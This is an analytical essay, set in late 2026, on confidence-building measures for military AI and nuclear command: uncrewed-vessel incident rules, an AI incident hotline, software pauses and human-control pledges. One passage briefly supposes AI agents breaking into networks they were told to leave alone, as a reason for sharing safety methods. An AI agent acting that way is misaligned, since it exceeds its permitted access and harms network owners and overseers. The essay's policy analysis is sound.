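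Confidence-building measures can still be useful despite these failures, since a hotline or a launch notice costs very little and can prevent a catastrophic mistake. The record suggests that measures last when they protect both sides from accidents and hardly restrict what either wants to do, as the naval agreement and the launch notices do. A government planning an invasion ignored the Vienna Document because it was an obstacle to that plan.

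### What remains in late 2026

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, expired on 5 February 2026. It had already lost much of its value for building confidence, because inspections stopped in 2020 due to the pandemic and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. President Trump did not commit to this and wanted a new treaty that included China, which has refused.

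Several older measures survive because they do not depend on New START.

| Countries | Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | Hotline (1963) and risk reduction centres (1987) | In place |
| United States and Russia | Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | In force, though the navies have missed some annual meetings |
| United States and Russia | Notice of missile launches (1988) and bomber exercises (1989) | In force; neither side has publicly accused the other of stopping |
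| United States, Russia and other European states | Vienna Document | Exists on paper, but Russia does not supply its data |
| United States and China | Hotline (1998), defence telephone link (2008), maritime meetings and rules for encounters | In place, but China has often suspended contact |
| United States and China | Notice of missile launches | No agreement |
| Russia and China | Hotline (1998) and notice of missile launches (2009) | In force |

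An agreement that remains in force does not guarantee good behaviour. In April 2016 a Russian attack aircraft passed within an estimated 30 feet of an American destroyer in the Baltic Sea. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported that the two countries reaffirmed the naval agreement two months later. The pandemic prevented the agreement's annual meeting in 2020, but officers from both countries met in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

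On the day New START expired, Washington and Moscow agreed to restore the high-level military dialogue they had suspended in 2021, but talks on nuclear weapons did not follow. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Later that August, the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least a day's notice of long-range missile tests and space launches. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal (state broadcaster RT, *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026), even though Russia already sends the United States notices of its missile launches.

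Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said their declaration would not force anyone to comply. Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit* reported that Xi also called for open channels and early consultation on sensitive issues.

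A launch-notice agreement between the United States and China would be a modest first step. China may fear that advance notice would help American intelligence prepare to watch its tests, but it already publishes warnings to ships and aircraft before many launches. In September 2024 it also notified the United States and several other countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. Alberque and colleagues recommend building on that precedent. An agreement would not resolve disputes over Taiwan or the size of China's arsenal, but the United States and the Soviet Union reached their 1988 agreement without settling any of their disputes.

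## Which confidence-building measures could work for military AI?

Rivals can use satellites to check a notice of a missile launch, but they have no comparable way to check a promise about AI. A patrol boat looks the same from outside whether a person or a program is steering it, and a navy can change the software on every boat the day after showing it to inspectors.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an exchange between American and Chinese experts opened by Sisson, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl describes two difficulties in monitoring military AI. The same software, such as a program for breaking into networks, may sit on both military and civilian computers. Outsiders can also hardly tell which military drones or satellites use AI, so they have nothing to count. Openness can also help an adversary. For example, a navy that reveals that its boats' cameras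 work badly in heavy rain tells its rival when to attack. Kahl expects governments to avoid some agreements for fear of exposing weaknesses and helping spies.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) concludes that states are unlikely to agree on limits to AI in nuclear systems, because checking compliance would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful. Its *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that cooperation might have better prospects where AI and nuclear weapons meet than in other areas of either field. Both could be right, since a limit is worth little if nobody can check it, but some exchanges of information help without inspections. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and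 Stability?*, makes a similar distinction about the latest American-Chinese plans, which have no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI.

The main proposals differ in when they help and in how much damage a cheat could do.

| Measure | When it helps | What a rival could check | What a deceptive state could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Before and during an encounter | How vessels and aircraft move | An excuse for a deliberate collision |
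| Hotline for AI incidents | During a slow crisis or after a fast clash | Who sent a message, but not whether it is true | Time, by calling an attack an accident |
| Agreed pauses | During machine-speed fighting | How quickly the other side's forces respond | A free first blow |
| No autonomous attacks on nuclear command | Before a crisis | Some intrusions, but rarely who or what ordered them | A hidden foothold in the network |
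| Exchange of testing practices | Before deployment | Whether the procedures make sense, but not whether anyone follows them | Knowledge of what the rival fails to test |
| Shared safety methods | Before deployment | Whether a method works | Free research |

### Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft

In a 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an autonomous incidents agreement similar to the 1972 Soviet-American naval agreement. It would govern how machines behave, which a rival can watch on radar, but not their software. They also suggested marking autonomous systems and declaring some areas off limits to them.

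Such an agreement might require an uncrewed vessel to stay 500 metres from foreign warships and to broadcast a signal that nobody is aboard. After a collision, other uncrewed vessels nearby would have to turn away. Each navy would name an office that the other could contact at any hour. A false signal is easy to send, so the distance rule is more useful than the signal rule. Kahl would add a pledge that a person must authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as one ship shadowing another. He also wants advance notice of exercises with drone swarms, followed by a report on the safety lessons. A rival could check the notice by watching the exercise, but it could not see whether a person had authorised a shot.

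Rules for uncrewed vessels are a sensible place to start. Sisson points out that there is no accepted way to estimate the likelihood of any kind of AI-powered military crisis, so governments need another way to set priorities. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese contributor to the exchange, favours beginning with technology that is close to use while monitoring newer systems. Navies already operate uncrewed vessels, and the United States and China already have a forum for discussing them. Their officers met in Shanghai in November 2026 to review the existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for next year's working group, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Adding uncrewed vessels to those rules would be easier than negotiating a treaty, but would not make the rules any more binding.

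Predictable machines are also easier to exploit. If an autonomous American vessel always turns away at 500 metres, a few Chinese fishing boats could herd it out of a strait without touching it. A navy might accept that risk in peacetime, but it would want the right to openly suspend the rule if the boats kept coming.

### An uncrewed vessel rams a frigate

Suppose an uncrewed American vessel rams a Chinese frigate in the South China Sea at three in the morning and kills two sailors. A second uncrewed vessel is 5 kilometres away and heading towards the frigate at 55 kilometres an hour, so it will arrive in about five and a half minutes.

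The frigate's captain knows that the first vessel did not answer the radio, but not whether someone was steering it, whether the second one carries explosives or whether more are coming. The American operators ashore know that the video link failed shortly before the collision, but cannot tell whether the steering broke, a hacker took over or the frigate turned across the vessel's path.

| | Without an agreement | With an agreement |
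|---|---|---|
| First minutes | The captain may sink the second vessel; the Americans see two vessels disappear and may suspect an attack | The second vessel turns away, and duty officers exchange a short message in agreed wording |
| First hours | China tows away the wreck, the United States demands it back, and both send more ships | Both sides preserve their records and keep other ships at a distance; the United States recalls vessels of the same type |
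| First days | Each government publishes the video that suits it | Officers compare selected records and report to their leaders |

The rule about turning away matters most in the first minutes because it gives the captain evidence before anyone has made a phone call. Suppose the captain sees a 40 per cent chance that the collision is part of an attack. If it was an accident, the second vessel would turn away 90 per cent of the time. If it was an attack, the vessel would do so 20 per cent of the time, to look innocent. If the vessel turns away, the chance of an attack falls to about 13 per cent. If it keeps coming, the chance rises to 84 per cent and the captain will probably open fire. The captain may destroy a vessel that only has a broken rudder, but it would have no crew aboard. Without the rule, the captain could infer very little from the vessel's course, since it might have taken the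 same course on an ordinary patrol.

A deceptive state would try to exploit the next few hours by ramming a ship on purpose and blaming the software. The agreement could discourage this by requiring the owner to keep every vessel of the same type in port until it has found the fault. If the owner gained 5 points from damaging the frigate and lost 8 from two weeks without its vessels, it would end up 3 points worse off. An honest owner would lose the 8 points too, but it has good reason to recall vessels that might ram someone else.

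China might also refuse to return the wreck. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines and kept it for five days. Nobody had died then, and China would have a much stronger reason to keep a vessel that had killed two of its sailors. The agreement could let China hold the wreck as evidence as long as American officers were present when anyone opened it.

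In the following days, the argument would depend on the vessel's records. The United States would not want to hand over its software or camera footage, but it could disclose the vessel's position, speed and steering commands for the ten minutes before the collision. China would suspect forgery. Digital fingerprints could partly address this. A digital fingerprint is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The vessel could broadcast a fingerprint of its records every minute without revealing their contents. China could later check the records it received against the fingerprints broadcast before the collision.

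In the earlier example of an intruding AI agent, a 5 per cent chance of convincing forgery left an 8 per cent chance that the government was guilty even after it handed over the records. If fingerprints cut the chance of forgery to 1 per cent, the chance of guilt would fall to under 2 per cent. But fingerprints cannot show that the records were true when the vessel made them, and a determined government could program a vessel to record a fault that never happened.

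Doing this repeatedly would be harder. A navy whose vessels average one genuine collision a year would have five or more in a single year only about once every 270 years. A shared software fault could also cause a cluster of collisions, but then the owner should have recalled the vessels after the first.

### A hotline for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Staff at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had a similar idea, which they called an "AI red phone". They also wanted the two governments to define which threats from advanced AI would be serious enough to slow its development.

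The channel still needs basic rules. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. Kahl's proposal for a joint list of AI failures, sorted by type and seriousness, would help define "incident".

Who answers is a harder question. The Straits Times reported that the foreign ministry's arms-control department handles AI in China, while in Washington the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share the subject. The American official who has spoken most about the new channel is the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. If news of the collision reached the Treasury first, someone would still have to identify and contact the admiral responsible.

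A hotline can at best confirm who is speaking, and AI can now imitate voices well enough to make even that doubtful. Kahl therefore suggests that the two sides agree on ways to authenticate text and voice messages, and promise not to use AI to fake official ones. Officers could, for example, exchange sealed code words in person beforehand. These measures would not prove that a message was true, since a state that had rammed the frigate on purpose could report an accident and use the next 20 minutes to prepare another attack. The captain should therefore give more weight to the second vessel's actions than to its owner's statements.

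The strongest objection to a hotline is that it is too slow. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, also quoted in The Straits Times, says a decision by China's top leaders on how to respond "may take days if not longer". Automated forces can exchange dozens of attacks in half a minute, so even an instant answer would come too late.

Agreeing on the wording of crisis messages in advance could shorten the delay in sending them. If leaders had already approved the sentence "We have lost control of an uncrewed vessel at this position", a duty officer could send it as routinely as a launch notice. The Chinese Communist Party might still refuse to let officers send even a pre-approved message. Cutting the delay from one day to one minute would also be too little for an exchange that ends in half a minute.

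### Pauses written into the software

The best reply to the objection is that governments can act before a crisis to slow AI systems down. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop command systems from taking AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. It also recommends moving away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation.

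Under an agreed pause for conventional forces, software could shoot down an incoming missile at once but would have to wait ten minutes, or for an officer's order, before striking the ship or base that fired it. With ten minutes before each response, the 26 exchanges that took 26 seconds in the earlier example would take 4 hours and 20 minutes, which is long enough for a hotline to help. A hotline and an agreed pause are therefore much more useful together than either is alone.

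The weak point of this rule is the officer's order, because the pause disappears if the officer can approve a counterattack in two seconds by pressing a button. The two governments could make the ten-minute pause compulsory before any attack on the other's territory or command network, and give commanders more freedom to respond to a ship that is firing at them.

The wait lets an aggressor strike before the defender can respond, and the danger depends on how much of the defender's force would survive. A fleet could safely wait if a surprise attack could destroy only 5 per cent of its missiles in ten minutes, but if the attack could destroy 60 per cent, few commanders would obey the rule and no sensible government would expect them to. States would have to protect or disperse their conventional forces to make a long pause safe, just as secure submarines let a president wait out a nuclear alarm.

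An agreed pause before military AI systems respond would be easier to check than their code, because other states can observe response times in every clash. But clashes between nuclear powers are rare, and a state could respect the pause in small incidents while keeping a faster setting for war. The pause would then not stop a planned attack, but it could still keep a collision in the South China Sea from setting off a missile exchange that neither government wanted.

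Politics may be a bigger obstacle than verification. CNAS notes that some Chinese scholars expect a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans expect "hyperwar", in which combat becomes too fast for people to follow. A military that expects to win such a war through speed has little reason to accept limits on it. President Trump has warned that broad restraints on AI could give China an advantage, and Beijing sees many American technology controls as an attempt to stay dominant. Either government could still build pauses into its own systems without waiting for the other, though this would leave it somewhat exposed. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* likewise recommends reducing risks at home, for example by favoring uses of AI that leave time for human review and that operators can isolate when something fails.

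### Nuclear command networks and human control

In September 2026, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published parallel proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. The two take part in an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts that has run since 2019. Both want people, not software, to control attacks on nuclear command networks, but their approaches differ.

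Sisson focuses on a rule that only a person may start an AI-enabled cyber attack, which would cover strategically important infrastructure as well as nuclear command systems. Jiang wants explicit red lines, including one against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. According to The Straits Times, Jiang also calls for a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

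Both sets of rules would still allow a person to order an attack on a command network. Kahl had earlier proposed a stricter pledge that neither side would use AI at all to interfere with the other's nuclear command. All three are hard to verify, because engineers who traced an intruding program to the other country still could not tell whether a person or an AI agent had sent it.

An earlier promise between the United States and China not to steal business secrets by hacking had a similar problem. It covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*.

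A ban on all intrusions into nuclear command networks, whether by people or AI, would be clearer because nobody would have to prove what the intruder intended or how it worked. Intelligence agencies would object, because they may rely on access to those networks to learn whether an attack is coming. The governments would also have to specify which networks the ban covers. Sun notes that some missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A complete list would show an attacker where to look, but a short one would leave important links unprotected.

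A state that secretly broke such a ban could gain a great deal, perhaps the ability to block launch orders, so no government should weaken its defences because its rival has signed. The ban would be useful mainly for restraining a rival that does not want a nuclear crisis but might otherwise let its agents operate too freely.

Jiang's request for a definition addresses a different kind of evasion, in which two governments use the same words to justify very different systems. One government might mean that an officer checks each target against independent evidence, while the other might mean that an officer approves 200 recommendations an hour, at 18 seconds each. Sun warns that in many systems with a person nominally in or on the loop, that person does little more than give formal approval.

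A useful definition of human control would state how long officers have to decide, what evidence they see and whether they can realistically refuse. Each military could then test its own officers by planting 20 errors in an exercise. If the officers caught only three, their control would be mostly nominal. A rival could not be sure that the reported results were honest, but the military would still learn how well its officers catch errors.

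The United States and China may find it easier to explain their definitions to each other than to merge them. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the American and Chinese teams in the unofficial dialogue have worked on parallel lists of terms, one for each side, so that each knows exactly what the other means. Vague terms still appear in official talks. In November Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Under that wording, an uncrewed vessel could be allowed to fire on a frigate without human involvement, because the attack might not count as major until the frigate had sunk.

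### Exchanging tests and safety methods

Governments can also try to prevent the fault that caused the collision. Kahl suggests that the United States and China exchange the principles and documents they use to test military AI, but not the code. Bessent expected the November talks to include an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend keeping such talks modest and technical, with no negotiations and no discussion of export controls. After a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled, they recommend sending technical experts along with senior officials.

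The exchange could cover how much testing is enough. To be 95 per cent confident that a vessel collides in fewer than 1 in 1,000 close encounters, a navy needs about 3,000 realistic test encounters without a collision. If it changes the software every month, it must either repeat many of those tests or have a good argument that each change could not affect steering. Engineers from both navies could discuss that argument without revealing how the steering works.

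States would have to be more careful about disclosing test conditions. If American engineers disclosed that they had tested an autonomous vessel against one approaching ship but never against three, a rival would know how to confuse it. The rival also could not tell whether the navy followed its procedures. But a state that lied about its testing would gain little beyond a better reputation, and would be left with vessels that might ram its own ships.

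Sharing safety methods requires even less trust. The Center for American Progress wants the American and Chinese governments to declare that research on alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) and on keeping models under control should be public. If an American laboratory publishes a way to stop AI agents from breaking into networks they were told to leave alone, Chinese engineers can test it on their own agents without having to trust the Americans' claims about it.

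If the United States published methods for making AI agents obey, China might use them and publish none in return. The United States would still benefit if fewer Chinese agents accidentally entered American networks, much as one business partner in Schelling's example benefits from buying the other a padlock. However, the same methods may also make weapons more dependable, and a military that trusts its drones more may send them closer to a rival's ships.

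## What have states agreed about military AI and nuclear command?

Governments have agreed to much less than these experts propose. Since 2022 they have issued several texts on military AI and nuclear risk, none of them legally binding. They usually promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they have promised much less about the software this person relies on to know what is happening.

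| Text | Who joined | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Human control over nuclear use and the steps that inform the decision |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states, but not China or Russia | Good practice for military AI in general |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
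| UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | More than 100 states voted for it; the United States and Russia voted against | Risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications |
| Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 | United States, Russia and China | Dialogue on nuclear risks, with no mention of AI |
| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026 | United States and China, by the American account | Human involvement in major military actions |

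### From the working paper to the UN vote

The United States, Britain and France submitted their working paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have given up the right to nuclear weapons and the five that had tested them by 1967 have promised to pursue disarmament. The three governments committed to keeping human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" means the commitment covers the warnings and advice that come before a launch order, as well as the order itself.

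The United States tried to spread this commitment in February 2023 by putting the same sentence into the first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By November, when other states began to endorse the declaration, the sentence was gone. Under the remaining text, governments should test their systems, train people to resist automation bias, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures are sensible, but the declaration doesn't provide for inspections or penalties.

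About 60 states restored the nuclear sentence in a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit in Seoul in September 2024. China did not endorse it. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, China and the United States declined to sign the final document.

China did accept a narrower promise on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account included the same point, which makes it hard for either government to claim later that the other invented it. But the promise no longer included the word "informing", so it covered who makes the decision and left each military free to choose how much software to use beforehand.

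Resolution 80/23 goes further because it covers the whole system through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. It was the first of these texts to go to a vote of the full UN membership. A large majority supported it, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear warheads, opposed it.

### The conferences of 2026

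The NPT's members held a review conference in the spring of 2026. These conferences work by consensus, so one objection can block a final document. The conference ended in May without a final document, the third in a row to do so, and its members therefore adopted no common position on AI in nuclear command.

In November, states resumed talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which they have discussed for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons without producing a treaty. The convention does not cover nuclear command. The talks still bear on nuclear risk, because limits on weapons that fire without human approval could slow conventional fighting that might bring leaders to a nuclear decision. The forum works by consensus, which in practice gives the countries with the most advanced weapons a veto.

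No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban treaty, so its supporters do not need those states' agreement. At the treaty's review conference, 75 states appealed for human control over nuclear weapons. The appeal adds to the political pressure, but the governments that would have to change their procedures were not among the 75.

### What the three leaders signed in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a four-point declaration that addresses nuclear war but does not mention AI. The full text is in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the fourth point, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The other three points are about UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity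 of state officials from international courts.

The United States, Russia and China at least agree on what they signed. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, found that their published versions differ mainly in the order of the countries' names. China comes first in the Chinese title, and the United States comes first in the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

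The sentence about nuclear war is much older than the summit. Ronald Reagan used it in his 1984 State of the Union address, and he and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted it jointly in Geneva in November 1985. All five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT repeated it on 3 January 2022 in the White House's *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022), which adds that nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war" for as long as they exist. The five states were therefore endorsing deterrence while warning of its failure, and the sentence in Shenzhen is compatible with that view.

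The value of this statement is easier to judge from what followed the earlier ones. Within two years of the Geneva summit, Washington and Moscow had agreed to set up their nuclear risk reduction centres. But Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days after the 2022 statement and began hinting at nuclear use, as Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. The same words preceded both outcomes, so they predict very little on their own, and the 1980s were different because of the work officials did afterwards.

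Little of that work is visible so far. Croucher notes that the promised dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. The Korea Times reported that Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level, which could mean anything from arms-control talks to routine correspondence. TASS's *Putin, Trump, Xi adopt Peace Declaration* reports that the three countries will "maintain" a dialogue on nuclear risks, although a source had told Kommersant in August that Russia and the United States had no dialogue on nuclear weapons.

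The three leaders' military plans also suggest that they expect to keep relying on deterrence. China has more than 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have about 1,000 by the end of the decade. Trump has ordered the Pentagon to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with China and Russia. These plans don't contradict the declaration, since a government can expand its arsenal and sincerely believe that nobody would win a nuclear war.

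### Did Trump and Xi agree on military AI?

Trump and Xi also met separately that day. The main account of what they agreed about military AI comes from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who spoke about it on CNBC a day later. According to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, he put it three ways: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

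Only the first would clearly cover a small attack, such as an uncrewed vessel firing on a frigate. "Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who starts the software in the morning has been involved, in a sense, in everything it does that day.

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains no such agreement. It reports that Xi told Trump their countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention weapons or military decisions.

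| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A cabinet member's television interview | Official report of the meeting |
| Status | An agreement between the presidents | Something Xi said the two countries should do |
| Scope | Military decisions, or at least major ones | AI in general |
| Standard | A human is involved | AI remains under human control |
| Term | "Super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" |

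Xi's remark is weak evidence for Bessent's version, because Xi had said almost the same thing two months earlier, so the remark doesn't show that he accepted something new in Shenzhen. At the White House in September, he spoke of ensuring that the development of AI "is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

It does not show that Bessent was wrong, either. Official summaries leave things out, and Xi may have agreed to a sentence about military decisions that Beijing preferred not to publish. Bessent may also have heard a general remark about human control and understood it as a military commitment. Trump was vaguer than his treasury secretary, saying that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither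 government had explained, more than a week later, how the understanding would work. No agreed text seems to have appeared.

The incident channel and the work on military crisis communications are firmer because both governments announced them, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Both date from the September summit in Washington. The two governments also began a regular dialogue, which Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes as a way for each country to notify the other of AI-related threats. The article credits Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, with creating the dialogue.

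Even the name of the technology could cause disputes. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet in which the dialogue and the channel are both for "super intelligence". Trump prefers that term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House said Xi had agreed to use it. Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence" in November. The White House evidently means AI in general, but many researchers use "superintelligence" in the much narrower sense that Hendrycks and colleagues gave it. A government looking for an excuse could argue that its missile-warning software is not superintelligence, and so is not covered by any promise about it.

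The term "strategic stability" also needs careful reading. Both governments say they are building "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and in Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for it. In the Chinese account, this relationship includes trade, drugs, illegal migration and online fraud. The plan might eventually cover nuclear forces, but using the phrase does not commit either country to crisis stability.

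### How a state could keep its promise and still rely on software

Even if a nuclear-armed state sincerely promises that only its president can order a nuclear launch, software could still strongly influence what the president orders.

AI could change the warning that the president receives. In the earlier example, a satellite alarm during a crisis implied a 91 per cent chance of attack, and a radar that detected nothing cut this to 9 per cent. Suppose a program combines the two reports into one number for the president's briefing. Because this radar often broke down in past exercises, the program treats the lack of a detection as a fault and discards the radar report. The briefing therefore gives a 91 per cent chance of attack when the evidence supports only 9 per cent. If the country's forces are vulnerable, this error could lead the president to launch when the evidence favours waiting.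 The president still decides alone and without interference, as promised, but the programmer who wrote the rule about faulty radars has influenced the decision more than any adviser.

AI could also change which options a president sees. In the game with vulnerable forces, the best choice for a state that saw a 40 per cent chance of attack was to make a concession, and the second best was to strike. Suppose the staff ask an AI model for a ranked list of military responses. The model correctly ranks a strike above waiting, but leaves out the concession because it isn't a military response. A president who freely picks the best option on that list orders a strike, even though a concession would have been better. This worry is realistic because the models in Payne's wargames never made a concession.

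Finally, it could change how long the president has to decide. On Blair's timetable, the president can deliberate from about the 10th minute to the 17th, while ground radars begin to report. Suppose software wrongly identifies the incoming missile as a faster type and moves the deadline to the 12th minute. The president orders a launch just in time. Two minutes later, the radars show that there is no missile. The first American missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after the order, which would leave three minutes to reach the launch crews and persuade them to stop.

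None of the three cases would break the Biden-Xi promise. Nor would they break Bessent's version, since a human was involved each time. The 2022 working paper applies more directly, because warnings and lists of options inform a decision. Yet an officer who read the merged figure aloud would arguably satisfy it too, unless "control" means that the officer could see the separate radar report, had time to check it and was free to reject the software's answer.

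Broader wording would also not cover all of the danger. Automated conventional forces could blind a rival's satellites or destroy its command posts within minutes, leaving the rival's president with less time and information. The software running those forces would belong to the attacking country and have no connection to any country's nuclear command.

The narrow promise is still worth having because it rules out an automated dead hand like the one Lowther and McGiffin suggested for the United States, and it preserves the chance that a leader will doubt the computer, as Petrov did. A president who hears "91 per cent" can ask what the radar detected, but the promise does not ensure that anyone in the room will know.

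### Why nuclear-armed states resist broader texts

One reason is that nuclear command has no clear boundary, since some of its systems also serve conventional forces. A promise to keep AI out of the whole network might prohibit a program that detects faulty computer chips like the one that caused the false alarm of June 1980. A promise only to keep AI "under human control" avoids this problem, but governments then have to agree on what control means in each system. A cautious defence ministry could oppose a broad ban because it wants to use AI to make warning systems safer, but a ministry that wanted no restrictions would give the same explanation.

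Governments also worry that an agreement would bind them more tightly than it binds their rivals. American lawyers and members of Congress might hold the Pentagon to a broad promise, while nobody in Beijing or Moscow could hold the Chinese or Russian armed forces to one. Governments fear exposing weaknesses to inspectors, and Russian and many American planners want to keep rivals unsure how their countries would respond.

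China has another reason to be wary of talks that might lead to limits. Its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian stockpiles of more than 5,000 warheads each, so it has less motive to accept restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). A country with fewer weapons may also feel a greater need for fast warning, and may suspect that any agreement on AI in nuclear command, even one that doesn't cap warheads, is a first step towards the limits it has refused.

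Neither Washington nor Beijing currently seems eager to restrict the technology. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence" exactly where it was and that China's position was the same. China had not authorised him to speak for it, so his claim about its position deserves some doubt.

States without nuclear weapons see the matter differently, because they would suffer from a mistaken launch but have no role in preventing one. Many of them gave up the right to build a bomb under the NPT and think this entitles them to ask how nuclear-armed states manage their weapons. They take no part in Trump and Xi's discussions of AI, and the three-way summit made some smaller countries fear that the great powers would decide other countries' affairs among themselves. The General Assembly is one of the few places where they can formally endorse a common standard.

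Their critics also fairly point out that a country with no nuclear command system gives up nothing by voting for limits on one, so a lopsided vote is little evidence of whether the limits are workable. The better argument for a broad text is that the danger is broad. If software can turn a 9 per cent chance of attack into a 91 per cent one without playing any part in the launch order, a rule about that order alone leaves most of the problem to each government's private judgement.

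### Collective security, confidence-building or statements of intent?

These texts do not create collective security. Nobody has promised to act against a state that lets a machine make its nuclear decisions, and no existing body could find out whether a state had done so. The Security Council could in theory treat such a step as a threat to peace, but the three countries that signed the Shenzhen declaration can each veto the Council's decisions.

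The incident channel and the work on military crisis communications come closest to confidence-building measures. Both governments have confirmed them, and they could give a worried officer information that would otherwise arrive too late. They are still mostly plans, and will become confidence-building measures when named offices answer the calls. China's record of ignoring calls in a crisis is a reason to wait for evidence. The dialogue on nuclear risks is further behind and does not yet have a first meeting.

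The promises about human control are statements of intent. They reassure a rival only slightly, because almost any government would be willing to make them. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state is secretly automating its launch decisions. If an honest state would make the promise 95 per cent of the time and a deceptive state would make it 80 per cent of the time, hearing the promise lowers the rival's estimate only to about 17 per cent.

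A refusal would be more informative, raising the estimate to 50 per cent on the same figures. Governments refuse for many reasons, though. Russia has not joined the working paper, the Political Declaration or the Biden-Xi statement, but it might stay out of American-led texts whatever it planned to do with its own software. If an honest state would refuse 40 per cent of the time and a deceptive one 60 per cent, a refusal would raise the estimate only to about 27 per cent.

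Statements of intent may have more influence at home than on rivals. An official who wanted to automate part of the American launch process would have to explain why the United States was abandoning a promise it had made alongside Britain and France, and colleagues who opposed the idea could quote that promise even if no rival believed it. An unwritten understanding that one treasury secretary described on television has less influence, because officials on both sides could reasonably disagree about what their presidents had said.

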